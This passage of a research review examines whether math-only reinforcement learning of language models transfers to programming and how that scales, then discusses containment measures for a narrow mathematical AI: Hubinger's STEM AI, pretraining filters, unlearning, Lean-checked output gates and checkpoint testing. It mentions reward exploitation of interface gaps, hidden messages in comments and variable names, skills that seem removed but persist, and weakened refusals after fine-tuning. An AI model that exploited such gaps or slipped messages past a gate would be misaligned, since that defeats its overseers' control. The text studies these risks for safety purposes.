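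Liu, Wang and colleagues built a training method, Archer, on this distinction. In each solution, it lets the probabilities of the highest-entropy tokens change more in a single update. It keeps the remaining tokens' probabilities closer to the original model's, both within each update and over the whole run. They report that Archer beat ordinary GRPO in mathematics and programming at several model sizes. This supports the idea that much of the useful learning happens at the decision points, but it doesn't show that learning at those points in mathematics is what carries over to code. A direct test would run math-only RL twice, once with the decision points frozen and once with everything else frozen, and compare the programming scores.

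The single-subject runs support different explanations. RL on ordinary chat requests improved programming, which supports a general benefit from careful answers. In the Falcon-H1R experiments, training on mathematics helped contest programming but training on science did not, which suggests that the subject matters once a model already reasons at length, although the science run had a noisier reward.

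The strategy theory would combine both accounts. On that view, mathematical training favours approaches such as breaking a problem into cases or avoiding brute force, and some programming topics require those approaches more often than others. Qwen's programs shifted to binary search after purely mathematical training, which is consistent with this view.

### Habits that spill over

None of these explanations fully covers cases in which a model still has the skill but behaves badly while using it, as Qwen did with its repeated tool calls about axolotls. Zhang and colleagues saw a more extreme case in a 4-billion-parameter model. After RL on mathematics, the model would reach an answer and then repeat it. In one reply it wrote 106 over and over until it ran out of tokens, and 84.5% of its replies contained at least five boxed answers. Doubling the length limit didn't improve accuracy.

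The reward probably let this grow. A checker that tests only the final answer does not penalize a solution for repeating it a hundred times, and GRPO raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt. In the larger model's successful mathematics solutions, the reviewing model judged about 10% of the tokens not worth imitating. The share of these tokens fell only slightly during training, from 11.6% to 9.3%, so RL was still rewarding them at the end. In about 70% of the solutions sampled for closer study, the main fault was a mistake corrected later in the solution.

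SFT on selected passages from the small model's own earlier successes cut the share of repetitive replies from 84.5% to 21.5% and raised its average mathematics score from 52.1% to 63.7%. This kind of forgetting is shallow, because the model still had the ability but a habit of repetition masked it. A short stage of further training on the model's own text restored much of it.

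## Whether transfer grows with model size and training

Most models trained by math-only RL have between 1 and 35 billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Results from small models are a guide to stronger systems only if transfer changes predictably with model size, the amount of RL or the pretraining. Researchers have measured how gains in mathematics depend on all three, but have much less evidence about gains in other subjects.

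### One recipe at seven sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran math-only GRPO on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They trained both the pretrained and the instruction-trained version of each on over 50,000 problems, and ran every configuration three times. The share of unseen mathematics problems that a model got wrong, *L*, fell with computation *C* according to

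$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *E* is a constant for each size, and *k* measures how fast errors fall. For the pretrained models, the fitted values are 0.135 for *K*max and 13.1 billion for *N*₀. Ten times as much computation multiplies the error rate by 10 to the power −*k*. The last column of the table applies that rule, and the other columns give accuracy on 500 unseen problems at the end of training.

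| Weights (billions) | Accuracy, pretrained start | Accuracy, instruction-trained start | Errors removed by 10× computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 3% |
| 3 | 18.2 | 21.6 | 6% |
| 7 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 10% |
| 14 | 45.0 | 48.8 | 15% |
| 32 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 20% |
| 72 | 60.7 | 61.7 | 23% |

Larger models learned more from the same computation, but the advantage levelled off above 32 billion weights. A curve fitted to the six smaller models closely predicted the 72-billion-weight model's progress. The same formula, with different constants, fitted Meta's Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion weights.

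Accuracy also rose on four other mathematics tests, from school word problems to AIME. Tan and colleagues found almost no transfer outside mathematics. Scores stayed flat at every model size on HumanEval, which tests writing short programs, and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. On Zebra Puzzle, a set of logic grids about facts such as who holds which job, the largest models got worse as training went on.

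The logic result is probably weak evidence about models with 32 or 72 billion weights. Tan and colleagues list the 14-billion-weight models among the "largest" that declined, which suggests that they tested transfer only up to that size, although they don't say so. They published the transfer results as curves, without a table of scores, so the size of the decline is also uncertain. With only 200 puzzles, a single score could be several points off by chance. The answer format may also have contributed to the decline, because the puzzle prompt required a filled-in grid in a fixed machine-readable layout, while the mathematics prompts required a short final answer.

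The flat programming result is also limited evidence. HumanEval doesn't require the long reasoning that contest problems do, and the team's 4,096-token cap on replies may have kept the models from learning to reason at length.

### Mathematics training above 30 billion weights

Other math-only runs on larger models show no consistent effect of size. DAPO-Qwen-32B gained 24 points on LiveCodeBench, OREAL-32B lost about one, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost less than half a point. Their starting points and training recipes differ so much that none of these changes can be attributed to size.

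*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which assembled the problems Tan and colleagues trained on, provides a better-controlled test. It used RL to train a pretrained 32-billion-weight Qwen model on one subject at a time and tested it on the others. Scores on easier tests, including MATH500, HumanEval and MBPP, consistently improved after training on a different subject, but scores on harder tests, including AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, improved little or not at all. These findings cover all the training subjects together, so they don't isolate transfer from mathematics.

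HumanEval scores stayed flat in one project and improved in the other. The 32-billion-parameter run also shows the opposite pattern from the AceReason-Nemotron models, which had already learned to write long solutions before mathematics training and improved on LiveCodeBench after it. The 32-billion run improved only on easy tests, as one would expect if RL were teaching a pretrained model to answer cleanly, so it is weak evidence that a larger model transfers deeper skills.

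### Forecasting from the amount of training

Cheng and colleagues tested whether transfer keeps growing with more RL on the same model. They continued two of their Qwen3-14B runs, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics with some programming, from step 200 to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation used. They then fitted two curves to the scores up to step 200 and checked how well each predicted the later scores.

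The log-linear curve adds the same number of points each time computation doubles:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}$$

*R*₀ is the base model's score, *B*_lin is the slope, and *C*_ref is the amount of computation at which the line crosses the base score. The formula has no upper limit, but a score can't pass 100%, so it can only hold over a limited range of computation.

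The log-sigmoid curve, which Khatri and colleagues introduced in 2025, flattens out at a ceiling *A*:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

At *C*<sub>mid</sub>, the score is halfway between the base score and the ceiling, and *B* controls how sharply it rises. For the mathematics-only run on AIME 2024, the base score is 14.3%, the fitted ceiling 36.1%, the midpoint 810 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) and *B* 1.23. At step 200, after roughly 4,000 GPU-hours, the log-sigmoid curve gives 33.4% and the log-linear curve 34.1%, both close to the measured 33.1%. At 8,000 GPU-hours, they give about 35% and 38%, so a good fit to the early part of a run can't show which forecast to trust.

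In the extended training, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the log-linear curve. The run with programming levelled off on MATH500, AIME and ACPBench, as the log-sigmoid curve predicted. Both curves predicted mathematics scores reliably, but programming and planning scores much less reliably. Averages over all five benchmarks were also easier to predict than most individual scores.

The fitted log-linear slopes give the gain per doubling of computation, in percentage points:

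| Benchmark | Mathematics only | Mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| ACPBench | 3.2 | 3.9 |

At these rates, mathematics training would take about six times the computation to raise AIME 2024 by 10 points, and about 2,500 times to raise LiveCodeBench by the same amount. The second number is not a reliable forecast, since Cheng and colleagues warn that the slopes describe only the fitted range, but it shows how much more slowly programming improved than mathematics in this run.

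The fitted ceilings are even less informative. For LiveCodeBench after training on mathematics alone, the best log-sigmoid fit has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. For the run that included programming, the ceiling is 48.5% when the curve is fitted against GPU-hours and 38.0% when it is fitted against training steps.

Cheng and colleagues also derived both curves from their model of strategy choice, as approximations that hold over a limited range of training. Their proof assumes that training helps on the benchmark, so the curves can't forecast forgetting. The five forecast benchmarks don't include any on which mathematics training had made Qwen worse, such as IFEval and ToolUse. So it is unclear whether those losses grow, level off or reverse with longer training.

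### Programming scores through successive mathematics stages

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tracked programming scores over a much longer sequence of math-only RL. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 mathematics model with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions to mathematics and programming problems, then ran RL in stages with rising limits on the length of an attempt. The table shows the main points in training, but its rows come from separate experiments on the same starting model, so they may not trace a single run.

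| Stage | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 48.4 | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| Mathematics stage 1 (8,000 tokens) | 44.6 | 48.4 | 43.7 |
| Mathematics stage 2 (16,000 tokens) | 56.7 | 51.6 | 45.7 |
| Mathematics stage 4 (32,000 tokens) | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Released model, with code training | 64.8 | 57.2 | 52.1 |

Training on mathematics alone raised the LiveCodeBench v5 score by 4.7 points, a little over half of the released model's total gain. About 3 of those points came in the second stage. In the first stage, the models' attempts shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and programming scores barely moved. In the second, with a higher token limit and harder problems, attempts grew longer again and both subjects improved. This timing fits the idea that longer reasoning transfers the gains to programming, though the problems changed at the same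 time as the limit. The fourth stage added little in either subject.

Liu and colleagues also report that the gap in programming scores between two models narrowed from 5.5 points after SFT to 1.6 points by the third stage. They don't name the models in that passage, but they are most likely the ones trained on the fifth and seventh SFT datasets, which they name when reporting a similar narrowing on AIME 2024, from 6.6 points to 1.6. The seventh dataset was larger and produced the stronger model. If so, the weaker model gained about 4 points more in programming from the same mathematics training. Similarly, the original 7-billion-weight AceReason model, which started out weaker at programming, gained about 2 points more on LiveCodeBench v5 from mathematics training than its successor did.

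The original AceReason study compared models over many attempts, but it used a model that had also trained on code, so it didn't isolate the effect of mathematics training. Liu and colleagues later compared models after math-only RL with their SFT starting points, giving each up to 128 attempts per problem. The RL models kept a lead on both LiveCodeBench sets. Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model, however, had lost almost all of its lead on CodeContests by 256 attempts. Mathematics training therefore seems to help some models solve a wider range of programming problems, while only making others more reliable on problems they could already solve. AceReason's longer training may partly explain the difference.

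### How much pretraining determines

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, examined how the benefit of RL depends on pretraining. Varying both pretraining and RL at full scale takes too much compute, so they used chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on moves from human games, used SFT to teach them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then ran GRPO on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct.

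Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, a model's error at predicting moves in human games was a good guide to its puzzle score after a given amount of RL. Models with more pretraining started with higher scores and also gained more from RL. Each tenfold increase in RL computation added a roughly constant number of points, and that number grew with the logarithm of the pretraining tokens. For the 20-million-weight model, the best share of the budget for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

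The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. Versions pretrained on more text scored higher after the same RL and improved faster.

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, by contrast, RL closed most of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model. Those two models had the same pretraining and differed only in SFT, whereas Shen and colleagues varied the pretraining. Both results can hold if RL can make up for weaker SFT but increases the advantage of better pretraining.

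The chess models also show that RL can look like either amplification or discovery, depending on puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it brought out correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced wrong ones. For the larger models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts barely changed during RL, and more pretraining often raised it further than RL did with the same amount of computation.

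Shen and colleagues tested each model in the subject it had trained on, so their law describes returns within a subject. *Primitives and Paths* (2026), which covers a wider range of behaviour, describes earlier experiments that varied the mixture of pretraining text. In those experiments, RL concentrated a model's output around patterns that the mixture had already established. The same mathematics training could therefore strengthen different skills in two models pretrained on different text.

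### What follows for the leading models of 2026

Mathematics scores are the safest results to extrapolate. When extended to 671 billion weights, the formula that Tan and colleagues fitted gives a 26% cut in errors for each tenfold increase in computation, compared with 23% at 72 billion. Even this extrapolation is uncertain, because they tested nothing above 72 billion weights and no mixture-of-experts models, which, like DeepSeek-R1, use only part of their weights for each token. Cheng and colleagues cite some support from Meta, which reported in April 2026 that the training scores of its Muse Spark model rose log-linearly with RL steps, although training scores don't measure transfer.

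No comparable formula exists for gains in programming, let alone agentic work. How much mathematics training adds probably depends on what a large model can already do reliably. If the shrinking gains in the AceReason projects continue at larger sizes, a leading model already trained extensively on code has little to gain from mathematics. But a large pretrained model whose only RL is on mathematics may have many skills that it uses unreliably, and the training could bring out more of them than it does in a small model. Small-model results could therefore badly underestimate the transfer in such a model, which matters to anyone who hopes that a system will stay narrow because its RL contained only mathematics.

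Forgetting is just as hard to extrapolate to larger models. They might keep their other skills better, or they might lose some of that ability, as Tan and colleagues' larger models did with logic puzzles.

Tan and colleagues have already trained models at all seven sizes. Testing each model on LiveCodeBench, IFEval and a long agentic benchmark, before and after RL, would show how transfer and forgetting change with size up to 72 billion weights, without further training on mathematics.

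## Ways to keep a strong mathematical system narrow

Some researchers hope to get useful results from a very capable AI system, with less danger, by training it only on mathematics and science. Evidence on transfer can help show whether this would work, and whether other methods could keep a mathematical system from becoming good at anything else.

### The proposal and its critics

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described one version of the idea, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model "purely on abstract science, engineering, and/or mathematics problems", then use transparency tools to check that it considers nothing outside that domain. He thought the main benefit was that such a model need not learn how people think, which would make it much worse at deceiving them. He also argued that solving problems such as protein folding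 could bring economic gains large enough to make a narrow system worth having.

Hubinger thought that even with this training, the best possible STEM AI would probably have goals that put it at odds with people. A model that considers only its sandbox could also build other models that consider the world outside it. He therefore wanted a further safeguard to either stop the model from running its own search for ways to reach a goal or ensure that it ignores the later consequences of its answers. He also worried that a STEM AI would speed up technology, including the technology for building more advanced AI, but couldn't help make that AI safe, because such work requires thinking about people.

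*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, an essay on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), takes the opposing view. It is about "STEM-level" AGI, but its writer expects "such systems to be good at non-STEM tasks too". The argument starts from the human brain, which can do astrophysics and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, although evolution never selected for either. If one general ability lies behind all of these skills, a machine good enough at science will have it too.

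The brain example shows general ability carrying over to mathematics, but not that an ability built from mathematics alone would carry over to anything else. The experiments on math-only RL can't show this either, because they start from models pretrained on general text. In the Qwen run by Cheng and colleagues, the RL stage produced about 1.6 million attempts of at most 16,384 tokens each, or under 27 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on more than 500 times as much text.

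The experiments don't refute Hubinger's proposal, because none of them used a model trained purely on mathematics. They do undermine the weaker argument that a system is narrow because its RL contained only mathematics, even if its earlier training was broader. When the starting model can already write programs, a mathematical reward may make it write them more reliably.

### Training from scratch on mathematics

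AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, comes closest to being a strong mathematical system that stays narrow. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) made its training data without human proofs. They sampled nearly a billion random sets of geometric premises. A symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra, deduced every fact it could from each set. For each fact, the program then worked backward to find the premises and steps that prove it. This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs.

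About 9% of the proofs required an auxiliary point, one that the theorem doesn't mention. The engine can't add such points, so a language model learned to do it from these examples. On a new problem, the engine first deduces what it can. If that doesn't prove the theorem, the language model proposes one construction, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine runs again.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the engine alone solved 14. With GPT-4 proposing the constructions instead, the total was 15. A language model trained only on geometry therefore contributed much more than GPT-4, a general model of the same period. Unlike the models in the transfer experiments, AlphaGeometry's language model learned only a special notation for points, lines and circles, so it cannot sensibly be given a programming test or an instruction in English.

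A specialized notation limits which problems a system can handle. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh et al., 2025) reports that the original notation could express 66% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. The extended version covered 88%, but still left out inequalities, solid geometry and problems with a variable number of points. The system did not cover algebra, number theory or combinatorics at all.

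#### Did general pretraining help?

AlphaGeometry2 offers a partial test of how much pretraining helps, because its team trained some language models from scratch and fine-tuned others that had already learned mathematics in ordinary language. Chervonyi and colleagues found that the two kinds learned slightly different skills and that combining them solved more problems. The full system solved 42 of 50 problems, and a version labeled "AG2 with AG1 setup" solved 38. If "AG1 setup" means training from scratch here, as it does elsewhere in the paper, pretraining accounts for at most four problems, and the new search method probably explains some of those.

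Geometry is unusually favourable, though, because an engine can produce as many theorems as needed. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes another system, TongGeometry, that extracted 6 billion problems from computer-generated diagrams. For algebra and number theory, developers have mostly relied on human-written problems.

AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for those subjects, is an example of this dependence. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*) first pretrained its network of 3 billion weights on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, which they call an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller supply of formal proofs. The network then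 learned to imitate human Lean proofs, and finally learned by RL from its own successful proofs and disproofs.

The RL stage needed far more formal problems than people had written, so a version of Gemini, Google's general model, translated about 1 million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones. The table compares what people and general models contributed to the three systems.

| | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 | AlphaProof |
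|---|---|---|---|
| First training text | Computer-generated geometry proofs | The same kind of proofs; mathematical text too for some models | Code and mathematical text |
| Source of practice problems | Random diagrams | Random diagrams | Human problems that Gemini translated |
| Translation of exam problems | People | People; Gemini managed 33 of 44 in a test | People |
| Guesses at unknown answers | None | None | Gemini, hundreds per problem |
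| Extra practice on a hard problem | None | None | Variants, mostly by Gemini |

The last two rows matter most, because they describe help from a general model while the system is in use. At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and each solution took two to three days of further RL on Gemini's variants of the problem. This extra practice raised the success rate from 43.7% to 58.3% on a set of past olympiad problems, and from 39.4% to 56.1% on a set of university competition problems. It also used far more computation than the search it supplemented, which may explain some of the gain. About 15 points is therefore a reasonable upper estimate of what a developer would lose by using the prover without a general model.

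A developer who made that sacrifice would have a fairly narrow network that outputs only proof steps. However, Hubert and colleagues pretrained their network on text that included a great deal of code and tested it only on formal mathematics, so nobody outside the company can say how well it programs. Building it also took a lot of computing, with about 100,000 processor-days on Google's specialised chips to translate the problems and another 80,000 for the main RL stage.

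Top results in plane geometry didn't require general pretraining, but the strongest results across the whole olympiad have come from general models. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together scored 28 of 42 points in 2024, one short of a gold medal, and general models from OpenAI and DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard a year later.

### Supervised training and deliberate forgetting

SFT on mathematics lowered many scores outside the subject, so a developer who wants a narrow system might use it instead of RL. This would only work if the model had really lost the skills. The scores of exactly 0.0% suggested that the models had lost the required answer format, and the way Cheng and colleagues scored their tests provides stronger evidence of this.

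For two of their tests, HeadQA and MC-TACO, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed answers. The model didn't have to write anything, so it couldn't fail by using the wrong format. The other four tests in the table required a written reply.

| Test | Scoring | Qwen, before → after SFT | Gemma, before → after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeadQA | Probabilities of listed answers | 36.1 → 36.4 | 39.2 → 34.3 |
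| MC-TACO | Probabilities of listed answers | 50.0 → 66.7 | 76.5 → 67.4 |
| HaluEval | Written reply | 35.8 → 0.0 | 61.2 → 0.0 |
| Science | Written reply | 42.2 → 0.0 | 36.7 → 0.0 |
| CoQA | Written reply | 11.8 → 1.6 | 52.3 → 1.6 |
| ToolUse | Written reply | 30.9 → 4.1 | 43.3 → 9.3 |

When the format couldn't affect the score, Qwen lost nothing and Gemma lost 5 to 9 points, but both models' scores collapsed when it could. There are only two tests, and they differ in content as well as scoring, so these results don't prove that the models kept all the knowledge they seem to have lost. Qwen's large drop on MC-TACO in Huan and colleagues' experiment may also be a real loss. But it is probably wrong to treat a score of zero as proof that a skill has disappeared.

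The pattern of losses is also bad for safety. After SFT, Qwen was better at graduate-level science questions but much worse at refusing harmful requests. Gemma got worse at both, with a larger drop in refusals.

Cheng and colleagues' theory of strategy choice gives another reason to expect incomplete removal. Suppose every example solution uses the same strategy. Their formulas then imply that, late in SFT, the odds of the model choosing some other strategy on a new problem shrink in proportion to

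$$t^{-c}$$

where *t* is the length of training and *c* is the new problem's total feature overlap with the training problems. If *c* is 1, ten times as much training cuts the odds tenfold. If *c* is 0.1, it cuts them by only about a fifth. The skills least like mathematics, which a developer would most want to remove, would fade the slowest. They would also never vanish completely in a finite run.

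Neither team tested how quickly a little retraining would reverse its SFT models' losses, so the evidence comes from related cases. Short further training restored most of the mathematical accuracy that Amazon's web agent had lost, and it largely stopped the small model in *ROSS* from repeating its answers. In both cases the model still had the skill, and the training restored a habit. If the SFT losses are of the same kind, a determined user could probably undo them with little training. Retraining on a few hundred yes-or-no questions about unrelated topics would be a fair test of whether the zero scores on HaluEval last.

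### Filtering the text or removing the skill

Developers can also filter the pretraining text so that the model never sees, for instance, programs or instructions for using tools. Or they can further train a finished model to do badly on selected material, which researchers call unlearning.

The transfer results are a strong reason to filter pretraining data. Nearly all of the programming ability that Qwen showed after math-only RL came from pretraining, so filtering might have kept it out, but the choice of RL problems could not have.

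AlphaProof was pretrained only on code and mathematics, which is in effect a severe filter. The team made about 50 passes through this text, so the network processed about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly as many as DeepSeek used for V3-Base, but from a collection about a fiftieth the size of DeepSeek's. This suggests that a narrow corpus can support strong mathematics, at least for a small network that writes formal proofs.

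It also shows the main drawback of filtering out code. DeepMind included code on purpose to teach the network logical structure and programming syntax, because a Lean proof is a kind of program. Filtering out code would remove the skill that math-only RL most often improves, but it would also remove text that helps with mathematics. Mistral's model also got better at mathematics from training on programming alone. Models that check their calculations in Python would lose that ability too.

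Mathematical text also contains knowledge about other things. When the DeepSeekMath team pretrained a small model further on mathematics from the web, it got better at broad knowledge questions and kept some of its programming skill. Hubinger was mainly concerned about a model's knowledge of people, which would be even harder to keep out because web pages about mathematics contain word problems, arguments and advice to students. AlphaGeometry avoided the problem by using no human text.

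Small leaks through a data filter could matter because a capable network needs little text to learn a related skill. Hubert and colleagues taught AlphaProof's network to write Lean proof steps with about 300,000 examples, or 5 million tokens, in about 10 processor-days. The public code in its pretraining may have included some Lean, which would have made this easier. If 5% of a 14.8-trillion-token collection were code and a filter caught 99.9% of it, about 740 million tokens of code would get through, nearly 150 times as many as in those Lean examples.

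Removing a skill afterward takes much less compute than pretraining a new model, but it raises the same doubt as SFT. A model can score zero because it lacks the knowledge or because it has learned not to show it. An ordinary test can't tell these apart, but retraining can. If a hundred examples bring the skill back, the removal only hid it. A model that lacks the skill should need about as many examples as a similar model pretrained without that material. Few of the studies of math-only RL started from a filtered model, and none compared how filtered and unfiltered models recover. Shen and colleagues came closest by pretraining a small language model on mathematical text, but they measured only its mathematics.

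Filtering removes knowledge more reliably than it removes the ability to reason, so even a thorough filter has a limit that retraining doesn't reveal. A user might supply the missing facts, or the manual for a tool, in the prompt, and a model that reasons well can use them.

### Restricting tools and outputs

A developer who can't make the model itself narrow can restrict the actions available to it. AlphaProof is an example. Its network reads the current state of a proof and outputs a tactic, a short Lean command meant to advance the proof. Lean runs the command, and the system discards it if it fails. Anything else the network writes has no effect.

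To enforce the restriction, Hubert and colleagues limited how long each tactic could run and how large a number it could handle. Their software also needed an internal placeholder that can close any goal without proof, so they made it private to discourage the network from using it. A separate program then rechecked each complete proof and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. An RL agent will exploit a gap in its interface if that earns a reward, so a restriction that relies on the model's good behaviour is weak.

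A developer could put a general model inside the same arrangement. The user would submit a theorem in Lean, and the system would return a proof only if Lean accepted it. A strict developer would also delete comments and rename variables, since these could carry a message. This addresses Hubinger's worry about trickery more directly than withholding tools does. A model without tools can still write persuasive prose or a program for someone else to run, but it has little room to do either in a checked proof.

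But the abilities stay in the weights, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the gate. The gate is a workable safeguard for a system on the developer's own servers, but it offers almost no protection if the developer publishes the weights.

Requiring problems to be stated in Lean also excludes some mathematics. Each problem must first be translated, and the best automatic translator that Hubert and colleagues had before the 2024 olympiad succeeded on 60% of 50 representative olympiad problems with one try each. Its success rate was 81.3% in algebra and 33.3% in combinatorics. An expert has to check each translation, and a wrong translation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

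### Testing for transfer during training

The remaining option is to train on mathematics and keep checking whether other skills are growing. Researchers have already used most of the necessary tests, but usually only once, at the end of training. A developer could repeat them regularly during training.

In Cheng and colleagues' Qwen run, scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time computation doubled, which suggests testing the model at each doubling, for instance after 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps. The developer should also test after any change in the training recipe, since most of the programming gain in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* came only after the team raised the length limit and made the problems harder.

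At each checkpoint, three measurements outside mathematics would separate the main explanations for a changed score.

- **Average success over many attempts.** Cheng and colleagues measured the CodeContests gain of the same pair of models twice. It was 2.6 points in the general comparison and 6.1 points when they averaged over 1,024 attempts per problem with slightly different settings. A gain from a single pass through a few hundred problems is too noisy to guide a decision.
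- **Coverage at a fixed number of attempts.** Sixty-four attempts will reveal a solution that the model finds at least 4.6% of the time, with 95% confidence. Revealing one that it finds 0.3% of the time takes about 1,000.
- **A score that doesn't depend on format.** Multiple-choice questions scored by probability, as in HeadQA, show whether knowledge has changed when written answers suddenly get better or worse. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt does something similar for tests that need a written answer.

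The time spent checking programs is manageable if the developer saves the largest samples for the end. At the speed Chen and colleagues measured, checking 1,024 attempts at each of the 377 CodeContests problems would take about 58 hours, while checking 64 attempts at each would take about 3.6 hours.

Agentic ability needs a different test, in which the developer first gives the base model and the mathematics-trained model the same few agentic examples, so that neither does badly just because the controls are unfamiliar. The examples should teach the interface and as little else as possible, like those in which Lee and colleagues spelled out every operation. Any difference in the models' results would then come mostly from the mathematics training.

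One version of the test would use 0, 100, 1,000 and 3,000 examples. The study of office work used 3,000 examples in its preparatory training, and its model then improved on SWE-Bench Pro after RL. Comparing the trained model with the base model at each number of examples would help distinguish cases that look the same in a single score.

| Trained model against base model, no examples | After the same few examples | Likely meaning |
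|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No sign of transfer |
| Same | Higher | The mathematics training helped, but unfamiliar controls hid it |
| Higher | Higher | Transfer that is already usable |
| Lower | Same | The model lost a habit or a format |
| Lower | Lower | Forgetting that a little retraining doesn't repair |

The second row is the dangerous case for a developer who relies on ordinary benchmarks, because the system looks narrow until somebody gives it a little further training. Nobody has tested for this case after math-only RL.

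A long agentic benchmark can detect only fairly large effects. In the office-work study, the models before and after training got different results on about 112 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. At that rate of disagreement, a net change must reach about 21 tasks, or 3 points, to be significant at the 5% level in a sign test. Math-only RL raised AceReason's programming-contest scores by 3 to 7 points. If only half of such a gain carried over to software engineering, one run might not detect it, so the developer would have to repeat the training or use several agentic benchmarks.

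These comparisons measure what the mathematics training added, not the system's total capability. Qwen's base model could already solve most of the CodeContests problems given enough attempts, so the system would still be able to program even if nothing transferred from the mathematics training. A developer who wants a narrow system needs an absolute limit on each skill as well as a limit on its growth, and should apply the absolute limit before RL begins.

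The developer must also decide in advance what to do when a score crosses its limit. The simplest response is to return to an earlier checkpoint, but this also reduces mathematical ability. At the rates fitted to the Qwen run, going back one doubling of computation would lower the LiveCodeBench score by one point and the AIME 2024 score by about four, and it would leave the programming ability from pretraining unchanged.
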